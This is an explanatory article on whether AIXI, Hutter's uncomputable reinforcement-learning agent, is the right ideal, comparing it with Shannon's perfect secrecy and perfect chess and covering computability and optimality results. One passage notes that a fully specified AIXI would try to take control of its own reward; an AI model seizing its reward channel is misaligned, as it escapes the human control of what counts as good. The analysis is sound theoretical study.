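# Is AIXI a correct but uncomputable ideal, or a wrong one?

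## What is AIXI, and what is it claimed to be the ideal of?

AIXI (pronounced "eye-ksee") is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, learns from experience, and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced it in 2000 by combining two older theories. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, is a way to assign probabilities to future data without knowing what produces the data. AIXI uses these probabilities in sequential decision theory, a method for choosing actions given the probabilities of their consequences. The name joins "AI" to ξ (xi), the Greek letter Hutter uses for Solomonoff's probabilities.

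No computer can run AIXI, however fast, because its definition contains an infinite sum that no program can evaluate. Hutter and his collaborators have mostly held that AIXI defines perfect behaviour and that real machines fall short of it because they lack the computing power. Other researchers think AIXI would be the wrong goal even if computing power were unlimited. The disagreement depends on details of the definition.

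### The loop of actions and percepts

The agent interacts with its environment in cycles numbered from 1 to m, where m is the agent's lifetime. In cycle k the agent takes an action $a_k$, then receives from the environment a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward $r_k$. In the chess example in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), the reward is +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing it and 0 at all other times. A policy is a rule that maps every possible history of actions and percepts to the next action, and the best policy is the one that collects the most total reward.

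This setting assumes very little about the environment, which can have a long memory, contain opponents, and may never return to an earlier state. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models both the agent and the environment as Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. The agent writes its actions on a tape that the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on another tape that the agent reads. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access, a seemingly harmless assumption that AIXI's critics return to repeatedly. Hutter gives rewards only to the agent because he expects humans to be the environment, and we want to dictate to the agent what is good and bad, "not the other way round".

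If the agent knew the environment's program, choosing how to act would be easy in principle. With finitely many actions and percepts and a finite lifetime, there are only finitely many ways to behave, and the agent could calculate the outcome of each before acting. Hutter calls this part unremarkable. The hard part is acting well when the program is unknown, and for that he turned to Solomonoff's work.

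### Solomonoff induction

Before actions are added, the task is to predict the next bit in a sequence that arrives one bit at a time. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, gives the movement of the planets as an example, since a forecast has no effect on where Mars goes.

A universal Turing machine, U, can run any program, much as a laptop can. Once we fix U, we can measure an object's simplicity by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. This length is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, K. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. K is named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, but the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* records that Solomonoff had the idea earlier and for a different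 purpose, inductive reasoning.

Now feed U a random program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A given program of length ℓ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its chance. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that a program chosen in this way prints something that begins with x:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum includes every program whose output starts with x (the star stands for whatever follows). Every explanation that fits the data is therefore included, but short explanations get much more weight than long ones. The predicted probability that a 1 comes next is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$, the share of these programs' total weight that belongs to the ones that print a 1 next.

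To see why this works, suppose a 1,000-bit program prints a sequence and the predictor sees it bit by bit. That program alone contributes $2^{-1000}$ to ξ of the sequence so far, however long it is, so ξ never drops below $2^{-1000}$. But ξ of the sequence so far also equals its starting value (at most 1) times the probabilities that the predictor gave to each bit that appeared. Each time the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, this product at least halves. That can happen at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence is infinite, and afterwards the predictor favours the correct bit at every step.

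Solomonoff proved a more general result for sequences with real randomness in them. Let μ be the true probability distribution and suppose that some program can compute it. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu) + c$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits seen before time t, $\mathbf{E}_\mu$ is the average over sequences drawn from μ, and c is a constant that depends on U. The left side adds up the expected squared gap between the predictor's probability and the true one over all time. For a distribution of complexity 1,000 bits the bound comes to about 347 plus the constant. An infinite sum can only stay finite if its terms shrink to nothing, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities. Hutter derives a similar bound for decisions based on the predictions: the average loss per decision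 approaches that of a predictor who knew μ all along, and after n decisions the remaining gap is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The theorem assumes that μ is computable, and it is relative to U. A different universal machine assigns different lengths, and so different probabilities, to the same hypotheses. Defenders point out that the lengths differ only by a constant, since either machine can emulate the other with a fixed translation program. But for any particular sequence, as the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction*, the choice of machine can make the difference as large as one likes. This matters a lot for an agent that has to act before the long run.

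There is also a technical wrinkle that will look like pedantry until someone asks what AIXI thinks about its own death. Some programs print a few bits and then compute forever without printing another. Suppose that, after some history, half the weight sits on programs that next print a 0, a quarter on programs that next print a 1, and the last quarter on programs that have fallen silent for good. The predictor then assigns 0.5 and 0.25 to the two possible continuations, and a quarter of the probability has gone missing. A function that behaves in this way is a semimeasure. Formally, ν is a semimeasure if it gives the empty string a value of at most 1 and if, for every string x,

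$$\nu(x) \;\ge\; \nu(x0)+\nu(x1)$$

For an ordinary probability measure both hold with equality. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss.

We can't exclude the silent programs at the start, because no program can list exactly the ones that keep printing. If one could, we could use its list to construct another program that keeps printing but differs from every program on the list. Including the silent programs makes a complete list possible, as well as a mixture that covers everything on the list and is itself on it. Sterkenburg therefore regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity and doubts attempts to interpret the missing probability. In 2003, Hutter called the lack of normalisation "acceptable/correctable".

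### The formula, term by term

AIXI applies the same prior to programs that take actions as input. Hutter writes the simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is best read from the right. Here, q is an environment program, which takes the agent's actions and returns percepts. The last sum adds the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs that, given the agent's actions, would have produced exactly the percepts seen so far and would go on to produce the particular future under consideration. The agent learns through this sum, because a program that gets even one past percept wrong is permanently excluded from it. Deterministic programs are enough, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

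The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The sums and maxima to its left alternate. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action for the situation that would then have arisen. Chess programs alternate similarly between their own moves and the opponent's, but they assume the worst reply instead of averaging over replies. The arg max at the far left returns the first action of the best plan. AIXI takes that action, receives a percept and does the calculation again.

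In a toy case, the hypothesis class (the environments to which the agent gives non-zero prior probability) contains just two programs, one 3 bits long and the other 5.

| Program | Length | Raw weight | Normalised weight | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $q_2$ | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The raw weights add up to 5/32, and dividing by that total gives 0.8 and 0.2. With one cycle left, action A has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Action B has 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so AIXI picks A.

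Suppose there is a second cycle with the same rewards, and the reward for A turns out to be 0. Program $q_1$ predicted a 1, so it is ruled out and all the weight moves to $q_2$. Now A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, so the agent switches to B after a single observation.

The sums and maxima have to alternate so that the formula accounts for what the agent will learn along the way, as the same example shows. An agent that committed in advance to playing A twice could expect 1.6. AIXI's calculation gives 1.8 for starting with A, because with probability 0.8 it earns 1 twice, and with probability 0.2 it earns 0, finds out where it is, and earns 1 by switching. Starting with B gives only 1.6, even with the same freedom to adapt.

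The real AIXI has infinitely many programs in place of two. Once somebody fixes the sets of actions and percepts, the machine U and the lifetime m, there is nothing left to adjust. (Versions with an infinite horizon replace the lifetime with a discount, so that distant rewards count for less.)

### How uncomputable is it?

Planning takes a lot of computation, but a finite amount. With two actions and four possible percepts, a lifetime of 20 cycles has $8^{20}$ possible histories, about $10^{18}$. A big enough computer could go through all of them, but no computer could go through the infinitely many programs in AIXI's sum.

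An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and that Sterkenburg retells, shows that a predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence cannot itself be computable. Suppose a program could predict every computable sequence in the long run. We could then build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. This procedure makes the sequence computable, but the program never converges on it, which contradicts the assumption.

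Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use the same trick on the agent. If AIXI's policy were computable, there would be a computable environment that contains a copy of that policy, gives no reward while the agent matches the copy, and gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. AIXI would come to predict that matching the copy would bring zero reward forever. Even the tiny prior weight of this environment would then make departing look better than continuing to match the copy, which contradicts the assumption that continuing was optimal. This holds for every choice of U.

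But there are degrees of uncomputability. Logicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy by how much help a computer would need from an oracle that decides whether programs halt. Computable functions are at the bottom. Above them are functions that a program can approximate from below, with guesses that only rise towards the right value. Next are the limit computable functions, for which a program's guesses may rise and fall but eventually settle on the right value, though one never knows when they have. No ordinary program can compute the functions above these, even in the limit.

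The universal prior probability of a string x can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel for longer and longer, and adding the weight of each program whose output begins with x. A prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities. The approximations to both can only increase, but their ratio can rise or fall. The companion paper *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) classifies the different versions of Solomonoff's prior by how computable they are, and shows that the predictions are limit computable but not computable in any stronger sense.

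AIXI is further from being computable, for two reasons. First, if two actions have exactly equal value, a program can keep refining its estimates of their values without ever determining whether they are equal. Second, Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts rewards only along histories that never end, but under the semimeasures some histories do end. Leike and Hutter avoid the need to resolve ties by allowing the agent to fall short of the optimum by a fixed error ε, and they remove the restriction to unending histories by redefining value recursively so that every reward received counts.

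| Version of AIXI | What Leike and Hutter prove |
|---|---|
| Exact, infinite horizon, original value | Not limit computable for some choices of U; at most two levels above |
| Exact, finite lifetime or recursive value | Not computable; at most one level above limit computable |
| Within ε, infinite horizon, original value | Not limit computable for some choices of U; at most one level above |
| Within ε, finite lifetime or recursive value | Limit computable |

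AIXI is usually said not to be limit computable, though approximations within any fixed error are. This is true only for some versions of AIXI. Hutter called AIXI itself limit computable in a 2012 survey, but later results do not support this. Allowing some error is a small concession, because the error can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate. The difficulty comes from having to learn the environment. If the agent knew the true environment, and that environment was a computable measure with a computable discount, a policy within any fixed error of the best would be computable.

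A program that computes something in the limit will always produce a preliminary answer, but somebody has to decide when to stop it and act. Sterkenburg raises this problem for Solomonoff's predictor. If a computable rule makes that decision, the program and the rule together are just another computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule does, it is hard to see in what sense the ideal was attainable.

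### What its authors claimed for it

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter announced "strong arguments" that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", and said its major drawback is that it is uncomputable. In his 2003 exposition, he argued that such an agent would still be worth having. Unlimited computation makes perfect chess trivial, he observed, but it does not tell anyone how to drive a car or survive in the wild, because nobody has stated those problems precisely. He thought AI as a whole also lacked a precise definition, and he suggested AIXI as one.

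By 2012 Hutter was calling AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his), though he describes it as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm. In 2003 he had written that, computation aside, sequence prediction "has been solved in a universal way". The bounds above give that claim some support, at least for computable sources. The corresponding claim about AIXI has less support. Hutter words his main claim of 2003 as an expectation ("We expect AIXI to be universally optimal"), concedes that no bound like the one for prediction can hold for agents that act, and speaks in 2012 of "partial proofs". AIXI ranks highest in his formal ordering of agents by intelligence, but that ordering scores agents by their expected reward under ξ, which AIXI maximises by definition.

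Advocates of Solomonoff induction often call it the gold standard for prediction, and Hutter closes his 2012 survey by calling AIXI a "gold standard for intelligent agents" that practical programs "should aim for". In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a paper about the ways AIXI fails, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) still say it is "intended as" a nearly parameter-free formal gold standard for general AI. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) make a weaker claim in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, where they call AIXI "a Bayesian optimality notion" for reinforcement learning agents, which learn from reward. Someone can accept this claim and still doubt that AIXI defines intelligence, because it implies only that AIXI's choices are the best ones given its prior and its goal.

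Hutter's closing remark contains two claims about AIXI: that it is a gold standard, which is something to measure by, and that it is something to aim for, which is a design to imitate. An ideal can serve in one of these roles and fail in the other. An exam's answer key, for example, is a perfect standard for marking but useless as a guide to how a student should think. As a standard, AIXI implies that a real agent is better the closer its performance comes to AIXI's, however the agent works inside. As a design, it implies that engineers should approximate its mixture over programs, its preference for short programs, and its search through possible futures.

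AIXI's developers have wanted it to be both a yardstick for agents and a blueprint for building them. Hutter describes his method as top-down, starting from a general principle and deriving workable approximations, and he suggests regarding existing approaches to AI as approximations of this theory. Leike and Hutter require any ideal for a perfect agent to be limit computable, since otherwise, they argue, it would be "useless to guide practical research". That requirement makes sense for a blueprint but is unnecessary for a yardstick. Legg is more guarded. He wrote that the theory had so far served mainly as a tool for studying superintelligence mathematically, and he only hoped that it would "someday" lead to powerful computable models. He called the practical methods derived from it up to 2008 "a mere shadow" of the original.

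Suppose AIXI could be run in our world with unlimited computation. If it did what we would want a perfect agent to do, it would be a correct but uncomputable ideal, and the remaining question would be whether a machine with finite resources does better by resembling it. Critics expect it to fall short. They say that its definition places it outside the world it acts in, that AIXI does not appear among its own hypotheses, and that it has no sound way of reasoning about its own destruction. If they are right, the focus on uncomputability has drawn attention away from a worse fault that no amount of hardware would fix.

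## What does a right but unaffordable ideal look like?

Cryptography has an ideal, perfect secrecy, that nearly everyone in the field accepts as correct but hardly anyone can use in practice. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published it in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). If AIXI is a correct but uncomputable ideal, it should resemble perfect secrecy in the ways that matter.

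### Perfect secrecy

An eavesdropper usually has some idea of what a message might be before she intercepts anything. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext, the scrambled version that travels over the line, leaves the probability of every possible message where it was:

$$P(M=m \mid C=c) = P(M=m)$$

for every message m and every ciphertext c that could turn up. The definition puts no limit on her computing power. If the probabilities don't move, even an infinitely fast computer has nothing to work on.

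The one-time pad meets this definition. Suppose a general wants to send a single bit, 1 for "attack" and 0 for "retreat", and the eavesdropper thinks an attack has probability 0.9. The general and his officer have tossed a fair coin in advance to get a secret key bit. If the key is 0, the general sends the message bit as it is, and if the key is 1, he flips it. There are four possibilities:

| Message | Key | Ciphertext | Probability |
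|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

If the eavesdropper sees a 1, two rows fit, with a total probability of 0.5, and "attack" accounts for 0.45 of it. So she gives an attack a probability of 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, the same as before, and she would do the same if she saw a 0. Her estimate stays at 0.9 only if the coin is fair. If the key were 0 with probability 0.8, seeing a 1 would raise her estimate to 0.97 and seeing a 0 would lower it to 0.69.

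Longer messages need one fresh coin toss per bit, and no cipher with perfect secrecy can use fewer. Suppose there are 16 possible messages, each four bits long, but only 8 keys, each three bits long. An eavesdropper who decrypts the ciphertext with every key gets at most eight messages. She can rule out all the others, although she had thought them possible. To prevent this, the cipher must have at least as many keys as messages, so an n-bit message needs a key of at least n bits. The two sides can't reuse a key either, because combining two ciphertexts made with the same key cancels the key and reveals where the messages differ. Anyone who wants to send a gigabyte in perfect secrecy must first deliver a gigabyte of key by some other secret route.

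So perfect secrecy requires long keys, and people with enough patience can meet that requirement. The obstacle to AIXI is more severe, because no computer can run it at all.

The textbook chapter *Cryptography* describes the one-time pad, a cipher that cannot be broken. The one-time pad refutes the 1841 claim by Edgar Allan Poe that opens the chapter: "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve".

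### The affordable version

In the 1970s cryptographers invented public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the recipient can decrypt it. They built it from functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, objected that difficulty of inversion was the wrong requirement. A function can be hard to invert on random numbers but easy to invert on English sentences. It can also reveal part of a message without revealing the whole. A card game played over the telephone would be ruined if either player could work out the suit of a hidden card, and Richard Lipton had already found a one-bit leak in an earlier scheme for telephone poker.

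Goldwasser and Micali explain their replacement, semantic security, through guessing games. In the baseline game, a message is drawn at random and the adversary guesses some fact about it without seeing anything. In the version that most favors the adversary, the adversary chooses which fact to guess and sees the ciphertext before guessing. The system is semantically secure if no efficient adversary wins this game noticeably more often than the baseline game. For the general's one-bit message, always guessing "attack" wins 90% of the time, so the ciphertext must not help an efficient adversary do noticeably better than 90%.

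Semantic security becomes perfect secrecy if we give the adversary unlimited computing power and allow no margin. Goldwasser and Micali describe their scheme as passing "a polynomially bounded version" of Shannon's definition, meaning that the adversary's resources may grow only as fast as some polynomial in a security parameter k, which sets the size of the keys. This version has to allow a margin because an adversary can always try a few keys at random and get lucky, but the margin must shrink faster than 1 over any polynomial in k. In the lecture notes *Encryption*, Reyzin teaches semantic security as the analogue of perfect secrecy and points out that it also needs a distribution of messages for each value of k, where Shannon needed only one.

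Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The recipient publishes a number n, the product of two secret primes. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number that shares no factor with n and transmits the remainder after division by n. To send a 1, she multiplies the square by a published non-square before dividing. With n = 21 and the non-square 5, a 0 goes out as 1, 4 or 16, and a 1 goes out as 5, 17 or 20. The recipient, who knows that 21 is 3 × 7, divides what arrives by 3 and gets a remainder of 1 if the bit was 0 and 2 if it was 1. Anyone can factor 21, so a real system needs enormous primes. Without the random choice, an eavesdropper could encrypt a 0 and a 1 with the published key and see which one matched the message.

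The scheme's security rests on the assumption that telling the two kinds of number apart is hard for someone who doesn't know the primes. Goldwasser and Micali could not prove this. They proved that anyone who breaks the scheme can also tell the numbers apart, and they relied on the failure of mathematicians to find a fast method despite centuries of work on such problems. The scheme is also wasteful, since it turns every bit of message into k bits of ciphertext. Blum and Goldwasser soon found one that compared well with the standard RSA system in speed and message size, and they called its security "perfect secrecy with respect to polynomial time eavesdroppers".

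The one-time pad also has a practical version. *Cryptography* covers what it calls the derandomized one-time pad, in which the sender uses a short key to compute a long string that no efficient adversary can tell from coin tosses, then combines this string with the message exactly as in the original. Shannon's work has therefore provided both a standard, from which the practical definition is derived, and a design that engineers can imitate.

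### What Shannon's definition leaves out

If the general's enemy can change the encrypted message as well as read it, he can flip the bit so that an order to attack reaches the officer as an order to retreat. The cipher still has perfect secrecy, because the enemy has learned nothing about the order. Shannon's definition doesn't cover tampering, and neither does semantic security, whose adversary is a "passive line-tapper". Shannon also set aside invisible ink and other ways of hiding that a message exists. Cryptographers defined protection against tampering separately and built systems that have both properties. They had no reason to give up perfect secrecy as an account of secrecy.

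A second omission seems closer to what critics object to in AIXI. The adversary in these definitions sees only the ciphertext and the public information. But a cipher runs on a physical device, and the time it takes and the power it draws can depend on the key.

Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) showed how much this can matter. The private operation in RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two public-key systems, raises a number to a secret power. Kocher first attacks a simple method that goes through the secret exponent bit by bit and does an extra multiplication wherever the bit is 1. Some of these multiplications are slower than others, depending on the numbers. An attacker who already has the first few bits can retrace the device's calculation so far and work out which inputs would make the next multiplication slow. If the device takes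 longer on those inputs, the next bit is probably a 1. If it doesn't, the device has skipped the multiplication and the bit is a 0. The attacker then moves on to the following bit.

Kocher tested the statistics on a widely available cryptographic toolkit running on a 120 MHz Pentium. With 250 timing measurements, his method picked the correct guess over an incorrect one in about 88% of comparisons. A wrong guess is easy to detect because the later measurements stop correlating with anything. The attacker needs only about four times as much computation as the victim and doesn't have to solve the hard mathematical problem that the security proof depends on. In *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers*, Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues named this kind of attack and demonstrated versions of it on three ciphers that use a shared secret key.

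Shannon's original ideal is as vulnerable to physical attacks as the more practical versions that followed it. If a device applying a one-time pad draws more power when the key bit is 1, someone with a power meter can recover the key, and therefore the message, however long the key is. In *Physically Observable Cryptography* (2004), Micali and Reyzin described a "present crisis" in which physical attacks "threaten the very relevance of complexity-theoretic security". They attributed the crisis to the field having considered "only abstract notions of computation".

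So cryptography also puts its user behind a boundary that leaks, and engineers have tried to seal it. The obvious way is to make every operation take the same time, but Kocher warns that compilers and memory caches make this hard and that everything would have to run as slowly as the slowest operation. Random delays give limited protection, because the number of measurements the attacker needs grows only as the square of the noise. In his example, an attack that needs 1,000 measurements would need 10 million if the device added random delays with a spread of one second. Kocher prefers blinding, in which the device multiplies its input by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker then can't retrace the calculation, because he doesn't know what number the device is working on. Blinding slows the device very little, though Kocher notes that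 it does not provably prevent timing attacks.

Theorists took the other route and included the leak in their definition of security. The adversary receives the ciphertext and some information about the inside of the device, and a good scheme still leaves him no better off. How much information he receives is a modelling choice. Kalai and Chen (2011), in *Cryptography Against Continual Memory Leakage*, classify the options by whether data leak only while the device is computing with them, as Micali and Reyzin assumed, or can leak from anywhere in memory, and by whether the leak happens once or continually. *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket* presents schemes that withstand continual leakage from anywhere in memory. The device regularly replaces its secret key with a new one that does the same job, and the scheme stays secure even if the attacker learns a constant fraction of the entire secret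 memory between replacements.

These schemes still need a boundary, because an attacker who reads the whole key at once defeats any of them. But cryptographers found that they could move the boundary and keep the same kind of definition, in which an adversary sees certain things and gains nothing from them. A defender of AIXI can fairly reply to critics that a false assumption about a boundary doesn't by itself discredit an ideal. However, the private work tape in Hutter's model has to do more than the sealed cipher device in Shannon's, because it must stop the world from changing the agent's thoughts as well as keep them from being read.

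### Perfect chess

In 1950 Shannon published the first paper on computer chess, which included a second ideal of this kind, a procedure for playing the game perfectly.

In 1836 Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a famous supposed chess-playing automaton, and argued correctly that a man was hiding inside. Part of his case was that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic, as in Charles Babbage's proposed calculating machine, because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that no particular move follows from a chess position. Even if the automaton's own moves were fixed in advance, he argued, its opponent's free choices would keep interrupting them. Poe believed that one could demonstrate all this mathematically, "a priori".

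Shannon's procedure follows every legal move, every legal reply to it, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game ends because a long enough run of moves without a capture or a pawn move is a draw. The machine marks each final position as a win, loss or draw and works backwards. When it is the machine's turn, a position is worth as much as the best position the machine can move to. When it is the opponent's turn, the position is worth as much as the worst position for the machine that the opponent can move to. The tree of moves already contains an answer to everything the opponent might do, so the branching of possibilities makes the task difficult, as Poe recognized, but not impossible, as he thought.

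The tree is far too large to search in full. If a typical position allows 30 moves and a game lasts 80 turns, there are about $10^{118}$ games to go through. In the same paper, Shannon described how a real machine might search a smaller tree, stopping in the middle of the game and estimating the value of the positions there, for instance by counting the pieces on each side. The machine then works backwards as before, using these estimates in place of the known results at the ends of the tree. It took another 47 years, and several new ideas about which branches a program can safely skip, before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

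Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, explain AIXI by comparing it to a chess computer that plays perfectly by brute force. The comparison describes the calculation fairly, but it has a weakness as a defence of AIXI. The rules of chess cover everything that can happen on the board, and the computer isn't on the board, so no sequence of moves can damage it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard themselves call AIXI's separation of agent from environment a "simplifying assumption", and note that practical AI systems sit inside physical environments.

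### Solving a problem with unlimited computation first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses Poe and Shannon to argue for what he calls unbounded analysis, which means working out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before trying to solve it on a real computer. Someone who has such a solution may still be 47 years from a practical one, as Shannon was. But someone who can't say what program would solve the problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about what the work consists of, and faster hardware won't help. Shannon's outline would have been a better way to change Poe's mind than Deep Blue's code, because it fits in a paragraph and directly addresses his mistake.

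Yudkowsky tests whether a solution is real by asking if one could write the program. He imagines a theorist who claims that an ideal chess player picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", then gives this quantity a symbol and fills a paper with formulas about it. A programmer implementing the theory writes the code that draws the board and reads the opponent's moves, then discovers that nobody has specified how to calculate goodness.

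Taken strictly, AIXI fails this check, because even a very large computer couldn't evaluate its infinite sum. This isn't a serious failure. Muehlhauser and Hibbard point to variants that a finite computer could evaluate, and say that the problems they discuss don't depend on infinite computation. Yudkowsky treats AIXI as a success of the method. Because Hutter had specified the agent completely, nobody could answer "I didn't mean that" when others pointed out that it would try to take control of its own reward.

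He also describes two ways in which unbounded analysis goes wrong. One is that a theorist can simplify away the hard part of the problem. For example, to explain how an agent could design a successor that shares its goals, we could assume that the agent simulates the successor exactly and checks what it would do. But an agent that can simulate its successor in full has to be bigger than the successor, so this solution works only for agents that build something weaker than themselves. It doesn't explain how to trust a mind one can't predict in detail. Yudkowsky recommends stating exactly what the assumption removed and requiring the next attempt to address it. He adds that a paper that was too easy to write is a warning sign.

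The other way to go wrong is to keep the hard part and hide it in a symbol, and here his example is an agent like AIXI. If a barrier separates the agent from its environment and only percepts and actions can cross it, he thinks we know in principle how to write a program that would behave superintelligently given enough computing power. If the agent can take drugs or drop an anvil on its own head, then, when he wrote, nobody had such a program. One could pretend otherwise by valuing each action a as

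$$V(a) = V_{\text{intact}}(a) + R(a)$$

where the first term is the expected reward as long as the agent's machinery keeps working properly, and the residual term R stands for the expected value of everything the action does to that machinery. The equation looks like progress, but it contains no instructions for calculating R, and R was the question.

Much of the disagreement about AIXI concerns a distinction Yudkowsky draws between two idealisations that usually appear together. The first is unlimited computation, and the second is what he calls unrealism, which includes a world that waits while the agent thinks and a perfect barrier between agent and world. Shannon's chess program needs unlimited computation, but the rules of the game already provide the barrier. Someone can grant AIXI all the computation it needs and still ask whether its barrier is a harmless simplification or removes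 the hard part of the problem.

### Four tests

The cases above suggest four tests for an ideal that is right but needs more resources than we have. The tests are this reference's own, and none of the works discussed so far lists them together.

1. The ideal states the right goal.
2. Its setting can hold of a real user.
3. A feasible version keeps its form.
4. Coming closer to it helps.

The early public-key systems failed the first test. Their designers required that nobody could recover the message without the secret, but a system could fully meet this requirement and still reveal the suit of an encrypted card. Goldwasser and Micali's objection had nothing to do with the resources required. Shannon's perfect secrecy passes the test if we treat it as an ideal of secrecy alone. An ideal with a wider scope must meet more requirements. Failure to prevent tampering is no objection to Shannon's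 definition, but it would be a serious objection to a definition of secure communication in general.

The second test is a matter of degree. Perfect secrecy passes even though no device is perfectly sealed, because engineers can seal one well enough, and theorists can describe what leaks and prove that the scheme tolerates it. An ideal fails if nobody in the user's position could satisfy its assumptions even roughly, or if correcting them would leave a term like R that nobody can define.

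Semantic security clearly passes the third test. It changes who the adversary may be and allows a small margin, but it still compares what someone can guess with the ciphertext to what they can guess without it. Shannon's practical chess program also passes, though differently, by replacing game results with estimates. The test doesn't require the feasible version to be developed quickly or easily. If it did, perfect chess would have looked like a failed ideal for most of the 47 years before Deep Blue's victory.

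The fourth test depends on what "closer" means. Coming closer to perfect secrecy helps by definition if we measure closeness by how little an eavesdropper gains from the ciphertext, but it may not help if we measure it by resemblance to the one-time pad. A one-time pad used twice looks almost identical to a proper one, but it can reveal both messages. A cipher that generates its pad from a short key looks much less like a one-time pad, because it has little of the true randomness, yet it can be secure in practice. In chess, programs that search further ahead have generally played better, though Shannon's procedure doesn't guarantee this.

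An ideal used as a yardstick needs to pass only the first two tests, while one used as a blueprint needs to pass all four, where closeness in the fourth means similarity of design. The tests are based on two successes and a few failures, so they might miss some way in which a new kind of ideal could be right. They do at least separate the question of whether AIXI can be computed from the question of whether it is the right ideal.

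## Is AIXI optimal where its own assumptions hold?

Hutter designed AIXI for conditions in which the boundary between agent and world is perfect, the world is a computable environment, and computation is unlimited. Whether AIXI is the best possible agent under these conditions depends on what "best" means for an agent that has to learn, since a policy that is ideal in one environment can be terrible in another.

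### Unbeaten in every environment

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy collects at least as much expected reward in every environment and more in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including one that always presses the same button.

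If a challenger does better than the button-presser in some environment, the two must at some point choose different actions after the same history. We can then write a program that replays this history and gives full reward forever if the agent presses the button next, and nothing forever if it does anything else. The program only has to store a finite history and one action, so it is a computable environment, and the challenger does worse in it than the button-presser. The same construction works for any policy and any challenger. Hutter's theorem is therefore true, but the property it proves for AIXI holds for every policy.

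### Best on average

If every policy wins somewhere, we could give some environments more weight than others. Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, scores a policy π by its average value over all environments:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi$$

Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward of π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of ν, which is larger for simpler environments. A policy with the highest possible score is called balanced Pareto optimal. AIXI has the highest score by definition, but only if the test uses the same weights as AIXI.

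The weights depend on the universal machine U, and Leike and Hutter show that changing U can make AIXI fail the test. Suppose AIXI's first action is "left". We choose a machine that gives weight 0.99 to an environment where starting with "left" leads to zero reward forever and starting with anything else leads to full reward forever. The remaining 0.01 goes to all the computable environments in their old proportions. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and an agent that starts with "right" scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, we can also choose a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like.

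### The dogmatic prior

An agent's score on a rigged performance measure is little evidence of how good the agent is. But AIXI's own prior also depends on a choice of universal Turing machine, and a bad choice changes how AIXI behaves.

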